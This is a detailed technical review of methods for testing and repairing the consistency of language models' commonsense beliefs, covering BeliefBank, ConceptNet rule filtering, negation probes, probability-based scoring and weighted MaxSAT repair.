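If the model is equally confident in its answers about penguins and robins, no single weight on the rule that birds can fly will get both right. A weight can reflect how many exceptions a rule has, but not which things they are. In practice the model may well be more confident about penguins, and then a weight between the two confidences would work. But the information that penguins are an exception would then come from the model, whose beliefs the rules were supposed to check.

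### Default rules and the supply of exceptions

Default logic deals with exceptions by naming them. In ordinary logic, learning more never cancels a conclusion. Default reasoning allows exactly that: from "Tweety is a bird" one may conclude that Tweety can fly, and then withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inferences of this sort as defeasible, meaning that the premises make the conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it. A default version of the rule about birds could look like this:

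∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Exception(x) → CanFly(x))

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The program assumes that X is not an exception unless it has information to the contrary, such as a second rule that makes penguins exceptions. It then corrects the robin and leaves the penguin alone, which no single weight could do in the example above.

This follows the principle that a more specific class overrides a broader one. The principle works for the penguin because every penguin is a bird, but it doesn't resolve every conflict. Suppose pets are harmless and predators are dangerous. A cat is both a pet and a predator, and neither class contains the other, so the principle can't determine whether a cat is dangerous.

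A larger difficulty is listing the exceptions. ConceptNet has a relation, NotCapableOf, for abilities that something lacks, but hardly any triples use it. Allaway and colleagues therefore tried to generate exceptions automatically. They started with 653 generics, such as "birds can fly", and collected narrower concepts, such as "penguin", from ConceptNet and the language model GPT-3. An older model, GPT-2, then completed prompts like "Penguins can't ..." under constraints on which words it had to use or avoid. Classifiers trained on human judgements then removed statements that looked false, vague or irrelevant.

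The system produced 12,562 examples that fit a generic and 6,297 exceptions. Most of the exceptions came from narrower concepts supplied by GPT-3 (4,375) rather than ConceptNet (1,922). Human annotators accepted 91% of the top-ranked fitting examples but only 63% of the top-ranked exceptions, so using the exceptions unchecked would have let in many false ones. When GPT-3 generated both kinds itself from a few examples, the acceptance rates were 76% and 52%.

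Most of the output was also of little use for repairing rules. Allaway and colleagues count a statement as an exception if it names a relevant alternative to the property, so "semiautomatics can be used for target practice" is an exception to guns being used for hunting, even though it doesn't identify any gun that is unsuitable for hunting. Of 1,385 exceptions, only 43 had the form that a default rule needs, such as "penguins can't fly", and annotators accepted 47% of them.

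One filter kept only the exceptions that a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, labelled as contradicting the generic. This raised the share of acceptable top-ranked exceptions from 63% to 84%. Allaway and colleagues point out that the filter works because the NLI model is wrong. "Penguins can't fly" doesn't contradict "birds can fly", since generics allow exceptions. The mistake helps find exceptions, but a program that used the same NLI model to detect contradictions among a language model's beliefs would treat two true statements as incompatible.

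GPT-2 and GPT-3 are long out of date, and a current model could surely name more flightless birds with fewer errors. Using one to supply exceptions would make default rules much easier to write. But the model that supplies the exceptions should not be the model under test, because a model that wrongly believed robins can't fly could list robins as an exception and pass the test.

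## The cost and error rate of filtering rules by hand

BeliefBank relied on people to catch false rules, but Kassner and colleagues describe this work in a single sentence. Their paper doesn't report how many people checked the rules, how many hours they spent, how often they agreed or what share of the rules they rejected. It also doesn't estimate how many false rules they missed.

The published counts aren't enough to calculate the rejection rate either. The 121 concepts occur over 12,000 times in ConceptNet and yielded only 1,836 forward rules. The restriction to six relations must have removed many triples before anyone read them, so the reviewers may have rejected most of what they saw or very little.

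The early draft makes the filter look harder to reproduce. Kassner and colleagues got 1,798 such rules from 176 concepts in that draft, about 10 per concept. The final version has slightly more rules from 55 fewer concepts, about 15 per concept, although both papers describe the filtering in almost the same words. Dropping concepts can't increase the number of rules, so the team must have changed something else, such as the choice of concepts or the strictness of the filter. The crowdworkers' ratings in the draft could have supplied the missing error estimate, since many ratings of "rarely" or "never" would mean that the filter had let through many bad rules, but the draft doesn't break the ratings down.

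The hand check may also have covered only part of the rule set. The paper mentions it for the rules made from triples, but not for the exclusivity rules, which are 30% of the total.

*COPEN* (2022), a test of what language models know about concepts, documents a similar check much better. Annotators had to pass a qualification test before judging statements about the properties of concepts. Four annotators read each statement that was originally labelled false, and one read each of the others. Two experienced checkers then separately sampled 10% of the results. The team required obvious errors to make up no more than 3% of the sample, and agreement on the statements with four readers to exceed 85%. A 3% limit would allow about 55 bad rules among BeliefBank's 1,836, but BeliefBank's paper doesn't give enough information to tell whether it would meet that limit.

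### How much of ConceptNet is wrong to begin with

The error rate of the raw triples roughly indicates how much filtering was needed. For *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020), which compared several commonsense graphs, crowdworkers rated 3,000 random ConceptNet triples. They accepted 88.6% as always true or likely, rejected 7.5% as far-fetched or invalid, and couldn't judge 3.9%. They accepted only 41.7% of the triples from TransOMCS, a graph that software extracted from text.

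The ConceptNet sample appears to come from a subset of about 100,000 triples based on the volunteers' statements, so the result is weak evidence about the other 21 million edges. It also overstates how reliable the triples are as a source of rules, because a triple only had to be "likely" to pass. Raters could reasonably accept (mosquito, CapableOf, carry malaria), even though it produces a false rule. The 7.5% is therefore better treated as a minimum for the share of false rules that unfiltered triples would produce.

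Raters were harsher on the Japanese part of ConceptNet. In *Automatic Evaluation of Commonsense Knowledge for Refining Japanese ConceptNet*, Shudo, Rzepka and Araki (2016) asked ten people to score 300 triples from 1 (common sense) to 10 (not common sense), and counted scores up to 5 as a pass. They don't report the pass rates, but their other results imply that about 78 of 100 MadeOf triples, 80 of 100 UsedFor triples and 56 of 100 AtLocation triples passed. BeliefBank uses only the first of these relations, MadeOf.

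Some triples were plainly bad. One contributor, apparently trying to be original, entered that a greeting is made of "meaning that can be read from a phenomenon". Another triple had its concepts reversed, which placed a street at a car. In other cases the template may have been at fault, as when it turned the fact that people watch films into a stilted sentence about using a film for watching.

All ten raters gave the same score to only three of the 300 triples, but ten people will seldom pick the same number on a ten-point scale even if they broadly agree. The number of borderline cases is more worrying. Shudo and colleagues repeated their analysis without the triples that scored from 4 to 7, and their results imply that this removed 132 of the 300. For 44% of the triples, then, the result of a yes-or-no filter would depend heavily on how strict the reviewer was.

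Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *GOLD*, built a program to find false triples in commonsense graphs. They assumed that ConceptNet has no false triples, so their results don't show how many it contains. To test the program, they added false triples equal to 5%, 10% or 20% of the original number and measured how many it found. They made these by changing one part of a real triple at random or by combining random parts, as in (plastic fork, CapableOf, buy food).

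Deng and colleagues took their ConceptNet data from the same volunteer-based subset. If crowdworkers would reject 7.5% of it, the 102,400 supposedly clean triples included about 7,700 bad ones, more than the 5,120 artificial errors added in the 5% version. A program that ranked these real mistakes above the artificial ones would have scored lower as a result.

### ProbCT and its model judge

The most detailed figures on filtering come from ProbCT, a set of consistency tests that Richardson, Anderson and colleagues describe in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026). They generated the tests from Open English WordNet (a newer version of WordNet) and YAGO (a knowledge base about named people, places and other entities), so the error rates can't be applied directly to ConceptNet.

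A program produced 2,000 items of each of five types. Each item consists of one or more sentences and a logical rule about them. A small OpenAI model then checked every item and kept only those whose sentences were grammatical, unambiguous, true and about well-known things. A rejected item may be true but badly worded or obscure.

To check the judge, two people from the team independently rated 50 unfiltered items of each type.

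| Type of item | Example | Judge kept, of 2,000 | Both people accepted, of 50 | Judge accepted, of 50 | Share of the judge's picks that each person accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward implication | If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 1,049 | 39 | 22 | 91%, 95% |
| Transitivity | If a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a golden retriever is a mammal | 1,091 | 43 | 28 | 100%, 100% |
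| Mutual exclusivity | A golden retriever is a mammal or a reptile, not both | 1,468 | 42 | 38 | 95%, 97% |
| Negation | A golden retriever is a dog or is not a dog, not both | 956 | 31 | 23 | 96%, 96% |
| Spatial exclusivity | Paris is in France or Germany, not both | 915 | 23 | 25 | 88%, 92% |

The two people accepted between 46% and 86% of the raw items, depending on the type. Simple templates therefore produced many unusable items, even though one of the two sources was a hierarchy built by lexicographers.

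The judge removed most of the bad items. In each type, both people accepted at least 88% of the items it kept, but there were only 22 to 38 of these per type. For spatial exclusivity, 22 correct items out of 25 give a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 96%. Even the perfect score for transitivity, 28 out of 28, is compatible with a true rate of 88%. Combining the five types gives a firmer estimate. One person accepted 128 of the 136 kept items and the other accepted 131, so roughly one in twenty was still bad in some way.

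The judge also discarded about half of the good forward implications. Both people accepted 39 of the 50, and the judge kept at most 20 of those. WordNet is large enough to make up for this, but most ConceptNet concepts have only two or three edges, and losing half of them could leave nothing to test. Requiring items to concern well-known things may also overstate the model's accuracy, because a language model is more likely to be wrong about a rare animal than about a dog.

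The final tests are even smaller because Richardson and colleagues also had to remove items whose key word a tested model splits into several tokens, the units of text a model processes. This left between 307 and 975 items per type, depending on the model.

### What checking by hand would cost

Kassner and colleagues don't report how long the filtering took, so any cost estimate has to assume a speed. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) paid crowdworkers $0.17 per task to rate commonsense triples and estimated that a task took 30 seconds at most. The table is only an illustration, which assumes that two people each spend 30 seconds on every rule and that a larger collection would have as many rules per concept as BeliefBank.

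| | 121 concepts (BeliefBank) | 10,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Forward rules | 1,836 | about 152,000 |
| Working time | 31 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Pay at $0.17 per rating | about $620 | about $52,000 |

The larger job would take one person well over a year of full-time work, which supports Kassner and colleagues' view that manual effort is an obstacle to scaling up. But the effort required doesn't explain why a set of 1,836 rules has no published error rate, since two people could recheck a random 300 of them in five hours. If they found 15 false rules, the true share of false rules would probably lie between 3% and 8%, which is precise enough to be useful.

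Filtering probably takes more time than the table shows, because reviewers also have to read the rules they reject. If they reject half, the hours double. Thirty seconds is enough to decide whether dogs are mammals, but a reviewer may have to look up whether any breed of cat lacks a tail.

Finding good reviewers takes time too. For *Benchmarking Commonsense Knowledge Base Population with an Effective Evaluation Dataset* (2021), 671 crowdworkers took a qualification test, and only 141 (21%) went on to the main task, after extra training on tricky examples. Carefully selected reviewers can still disagree. The workers for *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* had done well on earlier ratings of this kind, yet their agreement was only 0.41 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With two reviewers per rule, someone would often have to settle a disagreement.

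Checking rules with a language model is much cheaper than checking them by hand. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) reports average costs of about $0.006 and $0.011 per triple on two datasets, using a language model that plans its checks and uses outside tools. At those prices, checking 152,000 rules would cost between $900 and $1,700. Commonsense rules could cost a different amount to check, because the triples in that work are about named entities, for which a program can often look up the answer. But the cost would have to be about 30 times higher to match the pay of two crowdworkers.

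### How errors add up along a chain

A small share of false rules causes more errors when a program applies several rules in a row. For example, a program might start with the fact that a poodle is a dog, then use three rules to conclude that it is a mammal, that it is a vertebrate, and finally that it has a spine.

If a share e of the rules is bad and the errors are independent, a chain of n rules contains no bad rule with probability

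(1 − e)ⁿ

With 5% bad rules, a three-step chain is sound with probability 0.95³, or about 86%.

| Share of bad rules | One step | Three steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |

ProbCT's judge achieved roughly the error rate in the 5% row, which may or may not apply to BeliefBank. Unfiltered ConceptNet would be worse. Even if its error rate were the 7.5% rejection rate, which is probably too low for rules, only 79% of three-step chains would be sound.

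An unsound chain can still end in a true statement. "If X is a bird, X can fly" is a bad rule, but it gives the right answer for a swallow. The share of false conclusions should therefore be somewhat lower than the share of unsound chains.

The assumption of independence is also too simple, because chains share rules. A false rule about animals can affect every animal in the test, so a few such errors could do more harm than dozens of false rules about narrow classes such as poodles. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with rules about the broadest classes, such as "animal" and "plant".

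### Whether a model can do the filtering

Older language models were poor at this job. Deng and colleagues had two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation compare 1,000 triples in pairs to rank them by how likely they were to be wrong. The triples came from the team's ConceptNet data with 10% added noise. The models found only about 27% of the false triples, while a program the team had trained for the purpose found 87%. Both models are now obsolete, and the results for ProbCT's judge suggest that even a small recent model does far better, although the two tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

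In *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (2026), three authors judged whether 100 triples extracted from documents were factually correct. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with their majority verdict with a Cohen's kappa of 0.765 (another measure of agreement beyond chance), and the team then used the model to judge larger samples. Those triples came with cited passages, whereas someone reviewing a rule such as "if X is a bird, X can fly" has no passage to consult and must think of exceptions such as penguins unaided. *TripleGrader* (November 2026) still describes human review as the usual way to validate triples that software has extracted.

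When a language model judges rules that will be used to test another model, both models may make the same mistakes. Suppose both wrongly believe that bats are blind. The judge would keep the false rule "if X is a bat, X is blind", and the tested model would get credit for obeying it, while a model with the correct belief would lose points. If both wrongly believed that spiders are insects, the judge would throw out the correct rule that no spider is an insect, and the test could no longer catch the mistake.

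It is unclear how often this happens. Richardson and colleagues used an OpenAI model to filter tests for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, which is safer than letting a model filter its own test. But these companies train their models on much the same public text, so the models can pick up the same misconceptions. Human reviewers can have misconceptions too. Many people believe that bats are blind, for example.

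A model can do most of the filtering, but people still need to check its decisions. For a large collection, it makes sense to have a model from a different developer sort the rules, and to have people review the broadest rules and a random sample of the rest. The sample should include rules the model rejected, because otherwise nobody would notice when it wrongly rejects a rule, as it did with the one about spiders.

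## Testing a model's answers against the rules

A tester can ask a model a batch of yes-or-no questions and count how many rules its answers break, without needing an answer key. Measuring accuracy does require an answer key, and Kassner and colleagues used the rules to help write one.

### Labelling the test facts

They replaced X in every rule with an entity that belongs to one of their general concepts, such as "poodle" for "dog". This produced a network of statements about poodles, connected by the rules. They labelled the statements that don't follow from any others, such as "a poodle is a dog", as true or false by hand, then used the rules to derive further labels.

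One hand label can determine whether many other statements are true or false. Once "a poodle is a dog" is labeled true, a forward rule implies that a poodle is a mammal. From there, another forward rule implies that a poodle is a vertebrate, and an exclusivity rule implies that "a poodle is a bird" is false.

A false label implies fewer other labels than a true one does. "If X is a bird, X has wings" implies nothing about an X that isn't a bird, so labeling "a poodle is a bird" false leaves "a poodle has wings" without a label. As the paper describes the procedure, no person would label that statement either, because in the network it follows from "a poodle is a bird". Statements like this would make good test questions, but many of them seem to be missing from the labeled data. Mitchell and colleagues count 601 predicates in the data, enough for 51,085 statements about the 85 entities, and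 only about a quarter of those statements have a label.

Kassner and colleagues report 12,525 labels for 85 animals and plants, or about 147 for each. Mitchell and colleagues count 12,636 and don't explain the extra 111. Kassner and colleagues call the whole set "silver" and don't report how many labels came from people and how many from rules. To the extent that the labels came from the rules, obeying the rules also helps a model score well on accuracy.

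### Counting broken rules

The violation rate leaves out every rule whose condition the model rejects:

violation rate = broken rules ÷ rules whose condition the model accepts

consistency = 1 − violation rate

Suppose a tester has ten rules about poodles. The model answers that a poodle is a dog, a mammal and a vertebrate, and that it has a tail but can't bark. It also answers that a poodle is not a bird, a fish or a tree.

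| Rule | Condition accepted? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If a poodle is a dog, it is a mammal | yes | obeyed |
| If a poodle is a dog, it has a tail | yes | obeyed |
| If a poodle is a dog, it can bark | yes | broken |
| If a poodle is a mammal, it is a vertebrate | yes | obeyed |
| Six rules that start from "bird", "fish" or "tree" | no | not counted |

Four of the ten rules apply, and the model breaks one of them, so its consistency is 75%. Counting all ten rules would raise this to 90%, but the six that don't apply don't test the model's answers.

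The consistency score can rise when the model's answers become less accurate. If the model also answered that a poodle is not a dog, only the rule about mammals would still apply, and consistency would rise to 100% with two wrong answers instead of one.

If a model denies every statement, no forward or exclusivity rule applies, so the consistency formula divides zero by zero. A tester who counts this as perfect consistency gives a useless model the top score.

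A model that answers "yes" to everything also scores higher than it should. It obeys every forward rule and breaks every exclusivity rule, so its consistency on BeliefBank's 1,836 forward rules and 776 exclusivity rules is 70%. It would score 100% on the forward rules alone, which is a good reason to include exclusivity rules in any test.

### Macaw's scores in 2021

Kassner and colleagues put the test questions to the large version of Macaw. Before any repair, it scored 69.3 F1 and 72.5% consistency. F1 combines precision, the share of the accepted statements that are true, with recall, the share of the true statements that the model accepts:

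F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macaw's recall was about 98% and its precision about 54%. For every 100 true statements in the test, it accepted 98, along with about 83 false ones. Nearly all its errors therefore came from accepting false statements, such as the claim that a poodle is a plant.

The team preferred F1 to accuracy because the test has far more false statements than true ones. A model that answered "false" to every statement would get most answers right, but its F1 would be zero.

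Macaw's 72.5% consistency is barely above the 70% that a model would get by always answering "yes", though the comparison is rough because the test may not use the two kinds of rules in the same proportions as the full set. Macaw did separate true statements from false ones better than such a model, whose precision would be below 50% because most of the statements are false. Still, its consistency score is weak evidence that it had any grasp of how these facts are related.

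### A different score for the same model

A year later, Mitchell and colleagues tested the same version of Macaw on the same dataset and got much higher scores. They were using Macaw as the starting point for their own repair system, ConCoRD.

| | Kassner and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 69.3 | 83.1 |
| Consistency | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| Labelled facts | 12,525 | 12,636 |
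| Rules | 2,612 | 4,060 |

Neither paper explains the gap. The 111 extra facts can't account for it, because they are less than 1% of the total. The larger number of rules could change the consistency score but not F1, which doesn't depend on the rules once the labels exist.

The definition of consistency may also differ. Mitchell and colleagues count a rule as broken when the model accepts the condition and rejects the conclusion. Taken literally, this covers forward rules but not exclusivity rules, whose conclusions are negative. Leaving out exclusivity rules would raise the consistency score of a model that answers "yes" too often, but it would not affect F1.

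The wording of the questions is therefore the most likely cause. Mitchell and colleagues asked questions such as "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?", while Kassner and colleagues don't list their question templates. A phrase like "is it true that" might make a model less likely to agree, although neither group tested this.

The unexplained gap of nearly 14 points in F1 is a reason to be cautious about comparing scores between papers. Mitchell and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Macaw, which scored 85.5 F1 and 87.1% consistency. The larger model's F1 was only 2.4 points higher, a much smaller difference than the one between the two papers.

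### Drawing a conclusion from two facts

BeliefBank's consistency score can show that a model's answers conflict, but not whether the model used one answer to reach another. In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly. Their program combined pairs of facts from ConceptNet and WordNet into conclusions. For example, it combined the facts that a whale is a mammal and that mammals have belly buttons to conclude that a whale has a belly button. It also generated false conclusions, such as that a salmon has a belly button.

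RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, was trained on 30,906 such examples and tested on 1,289 others about different things. Half of the test conclusions were true, so guessing would give 50%. Given only the conclusion, the model was right 65.2% of the time. When the input also contained both of the facts needed, mixed with irrelevant statements, accuracy rose to 99.7%. When the input included "a mammal has a belly button" but not "a whale is a mammal", so that the model had to supply the missing fact itself, it was right 88.8% of the time.

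Talmor and colleagues then asked the model about the missing facts separately. In the whale example, they checked whether it judged "a whale is a mammal" true and "a whale is a fish" false. They repeated the experiment with invented properties, such as belonging to "group-1", which the model could not have learned about beforehand.

| Model's beliefs about the missing facts | Accuracy, real properties | Accuracy, invented properties |
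|---|---|---|
| All correct | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Some wrong | 70.0% | 66.3% |
| All wrong | 13.0% | 7.1% |

The bottom row is the best evidence that the model was reasoning from its beliefs. The model was nearly always wrong on the invented properties, as we would expect if it drew valid conclusions from false premises, whereas a model that ignored its beliefs would have been right about half the time. When Talmor and colleagues added the correct facts to the input wherever the model's beliefs were wrong, accuracy on real properties rose from 88.8% to 98.3%.

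RoBERTa had been trained on thousands of examples of the same pattern, so these results show what a model can learn to do. A second version, trained only on general yes-or-no questions and, separately, on reasoning from stated facts, scored 79.1% when it had to supply the missing fact. After training only on classes such as "mammal", the first version also scored 86.9% on chains about parts, such as "a hand has cells, and cells have atoms".

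Similarity between words may explain some of the improvement. ESIM, an older kind of model without RoBERTa's pretraining, improved from 61.3% to 76.1% when it received the same statements. Its word representations, learned from text, reflect that "whale" and "mammal" occur in similar contexts. That may often be enough to pick the relevant statement without anything we would call a belief about whales.

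Like BeliefBank's, the answer key can be wrong about exceptions such as penguins, because a program deduced the conclusions by assuming that every member of a class has the class's properties.

### Negated statements

BeliefBank counts a model's "no" to a statement as belief in its negation but never tests the model on the negated statement itself. A model that would reject both "a poodle is a bird" and "a poodle is not a bird" therefore receives no penalty for the contradiction.

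*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested models on sentences with a missing word, including 2,996 made from ConceptNet, and then on negated versions of those sentences. BERT-large, a leading model at the time, completed both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence.

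On the ConceptNet sentences, BERT-large's first choice was the same with and without the negation 31.3% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the original version of ELMo, an older model. The correct answers to the two sentences should not overlap, so a match suggests that at least one answer is wrong. But a low overlap doesn't prove understanding, because a model can also change its answer from one wrong word to another.

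Kassner and Schütze suspected that models see too few negated sentences in training. To test this, they trained a smaller BERT from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It memorized the sentences it had seen but did badly on new ones, so balancing the text was not enough. After further training to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. The model therefore struggled to learn negation from text alone but could learn it from explicit true-or-false labels, at least for these very simple sentences.

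Adding a misleading word before a sentence can also change a model's answer. With "Talk?" in front of it, BERT-large completed "Birds can ..." with "talk". In a test on 146 ConceptNet sentences that the model had originally completed correctly, it got 82.9% wrong when the added word was a wrong answer it had already ranked highly. It got 52.1% wrong even when the added word was random.

All these models are now obsolete. In *Structured Knowledge in Language Models* (November 2023), Kassner wrote that progress on negation since these models had been enormous, but that the problem was "still not solved".

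### Yes-or-no answers and written sentences

A model may answer questions about negative facts correctly but fail to use those facts when it writes. In *Say What You Mean!*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested both abilities on 4,000 triples from ConceptNet, half of them true and half false. For a false triple linking "lion" to "ocean", they asked a model whether lions live in the ocean. Separately, they gave it the keywords and asked for a short factual sentence. A correct response would be a sentence such as "lions don't live in the ocean".

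The table gives results for the false triples, from prompts that each included two worked examples. The last column is the share of all triples, true and false, on which the model's answer and sentence agreed.

| Model | Correct "no" answers | Sentences with the needed negation | Answer and sentence agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 81.0% | 15.9% | 57.7% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 86.1% | 48.7% | 71.2% |
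| ChatGPT | 82.0% | 69.8% | 79.2% |

Flan-T5 usually identified the false triples as false when asked, but stated most of them as true when writing sentences from their keywords. Chen and colleagues call this a belief conflict. The writing task is a fair test of whether the model applies the knowledge shown in its answers, because the instructions asked for a factual sentence and the worked examples included negative sentences. The format may still explain part of the problem, since a list of keywords seems to encourage the model to write a sentence that connects them.

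The gap was much smaller for ChatGPT, and with ten examples it shrank to about 7 points (85.7% against 78.4%). These models date from 2022 and early 2023, and current ones may have closed the gap. But for the older models, a test using only yes-or-no questions would have poorly predicted what they wrote.

The false triples are unevenly distributed, with 1,084 of 2,000 about what someone or something wants and only 108 about what kind of thing something is. Some triples also make poor questions, such as "is swimming full of water?" In a sample of 50 questions, 94% were valid, so even a perfect model would probably score somewhat below 100%.

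### Using probabilities instead of yes and no

A yes-or-no test treats a model that gives a statement a 51% probability of being true the same as one that gives it 99%. ModelLog, which Richardson and colleagues published in September 2026, uses the probabilities directly. They applied it to ProbCT, their consistency tests built from WordNet and YAGO.

ModelLog prompts the model with the start of a sentence instead of a question. For example, it gives the model "A golden retriever is a" and looks up the probabilities of "dog" and "mammal" as the next token. These raw probabilities are too low to use directly, because the two correct words share a total of 100% with every other possible continuation.

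The method therefore multiplies the odds of each word by roughly the number of plausible continuations, which it estimates from how widely the model spreads its probability. Suppose "mammal" has a raw probability of 2% and there are about 50 plausible continuations. The raw odds are 0.02 to 0.98, and multiplying by 50 makes them about even, so ModelLog would give "mammal" about a 50% probability of being acceptable.

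The next step is to calculate the satisfaction probability, the chance that the rule holds given these numbers. Imagine that after correction "dog" has a probability of 0.8 and "mammal" 0.6. ModelLog treats the two as independent, which gives four cases for the rule "if it is a dog, it is a mammal":

| Dog | Mammal | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | holds |
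| true | false | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | broken |
| false | true | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | holds |
| false | false | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | holds |

The satisfaction probability is 0.48 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.68. That sounds respectable, but an implication holds in three of the four cases, so a model that gave every word a probability of 50% would get 0.75. ModelLog corrects for this:

corrected score = (satisfaction probability − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

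Here the result is (0.68 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25 = −0.28, which is worse than chance. The model would pass a yes-or-no test of the rule, because it assigns both statements a probability above 0.5. ModelLog is stricter than that test when a model assigns a higher probability to the condition than to what follows from it.

### Why larger models scored lower

The main ProbCT score is the share of items on which a model does better than chance. Richardson and colleagues tested twelve pretrained models from three families. The larger models generally did worse on implications and on longer rules that chain two facts together.

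| Family | Sizes compared | Implication | Two-fact chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 12 billion | 79.7% → 45.2% | 81.0% → 40.4% |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion and 8 billion | 68.7% → 50.0% | 52.7% → 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 82.8% → 64.1% | 76.4% → 56.4% |

One of the printed examples suggests why. The sentence begins "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of", and the rule is that if "flea" is a correct answer, "insect" must be too. The smallest Gemma model gave "flea" a corrected probability of 7% and "insect" 78%. It passed easily because a rule is hard to break when its condition is so unlikely. The 12-billion-parameter model gave "flea" 83% and "insect" 3%, and failed badly.

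But the larger model gave the better answer. *Ctenocephalides felis* is the cat flea, and a writer who knew that would end the sentence with "flea". The low figure for "insect" probably means that the word is unlikely to come next, not that the model would answer "no" if asked whether fleas are insects. ModelLog's correction is supposed to separate these two cases, but it seems to have been too weak here. The small model benefited from the same loophole as a model that answers "no" to everything.

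A second analysis supports this explanation. Richardson and colleagues also scored the models on whether they gave high probabilities to all the true statements in an item, which closes the loophole. On the implication items, the decline disappeared for Gemma (39.5% for the smallest model and 40.7% for the largest) and Qwen (51.6% and 53.3%). It remained for Llama, which fell from 60.8% to 43.9%. The larger Llama models were about as confident of the specific word as the smallest one, but less confident of the broader word. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

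The other ProbCT tests require exactly one of two statements to be true. A model beats chance on these only if it puts one statement above 50% and the other below. On negation, where the pair might be "a golden retriever is a dog" and "a golden retriever is not a dog", models did this on only 15.9% to 23.1% of the items, with little sign of improvement with size. They did better on classes that exclude each other, such as mammals and reptiles, scoring between 48.7% and 68.2%.

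Some of these scores depend heavily on how ModelLog corrects the raw probabilities. On pairs of claims about places, such as Paris being in France or in Germany, the largest Gemma model scored 23.8% with the standard correction and 59.4% with an alternative. The decline on implications appeared with all three corrections that Richardson and colleagues tried, so that finding is more robust than the low scores for places.

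The largest of the twelve models in the study has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. All twelve were pretrained models that continue text, not chatbots trained to answer questions. ModelLog can also handle only conclusions that fit in one token, which rules out most ConceptNet phrases, such as "guard your house".

### Evidence on newer models

Reading a model's belief from a single token can make the model look less consistent than it is. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released in August 2026, to classify pairs of sentences and medical abstracts. For each possible label, they asked whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was not correct. The two probabilities should add up to 1. When they read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, the sums differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the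 model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 cases. When they asked the model to write down its probabilities instead, the average error was 0.122, and it answered "no" to both in only 10 cases.

Much of the inconsistency therefore came from how the team extracted the probabilities. The same may be true of ProbCT's poor results on negation, because ModelLog also relies on single tokens. But the written probabilities were not fully consistent either, since both statements were rated above 50% in 47 cases. Jev, a commercial model trained to return probabilities directly, did better, with an average error of 0.064.

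Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly 1. This is much better than BERT's "birds cannot fly", although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

Newer models also seem less easily distracted. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence on the same topic before each question and measured how much the answers changed. Across 26 models, newer models tended to give more stable answers to high-school statistics questions. However, a neutral sentence is a gentler test than the misleading words Kassner and Schütze used, and statistics questions are very different from facts about birds.

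Neither result settles how well a recent model would follow rules like BeliefBank's. A model's probabilities for a statement and its negation can add up to 1, and stay the same whatever sentence comes before the statement, while the model still labels "a sparrow is a bird" true and "a sparrow has feet" false.

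## Repairing answers with a constraint solver

When a model's answers break a rule, BeliefBank uses a constraint solver to determine which answer to change. A constraint solver is a program that searches for the true and false labels that best fit a list of conditions. The system stores the model's answers, and the solver corrects the stored copies without changing the model itself.

### Finding the cheapest set of answers

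Solving an ordinary satisfiability problem means finding out whether any assignment of true and false values meets every condition on a list. In weighted MaxSAT, each condition has a penalty for breaking it, and the solver looks for the assignment with the lowest total penalty. It may break one condition to avoid a larger penalty from breaking others.

BeliefBank puts both the answers and the rules on the list. Flipping an answer costs the model's confidence in it, multiplied by a scaling factor, and breaking a rule costs the rule's weight:

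total penalty = confidence of the flipped answers + weight of the broken rules

The two parts conflict because flipping more answers can satisfy more rules but moves the system further from the model's original answers.

Suppose Macaw answers that the pine from the first section is a plant (confidence 0.8), a tree (0.9) and a vertebrate (0.7). One rule, with a weight of 0.8, is that every tree is a plant. Another, with a weight of 1.0, is that no plant is a vertebrate. These numbers are invented, and the scaling factor is 1. Each of the three answers can be true or false, so there are eight possible outcomes.

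| Answers flipped | Cost of flipping | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **vertebrate** | **0.7** | **0** | **0.7** |
| plant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| tree | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| plant, tree | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| tree, vertebrate | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| plant, vertebrate | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| all three | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

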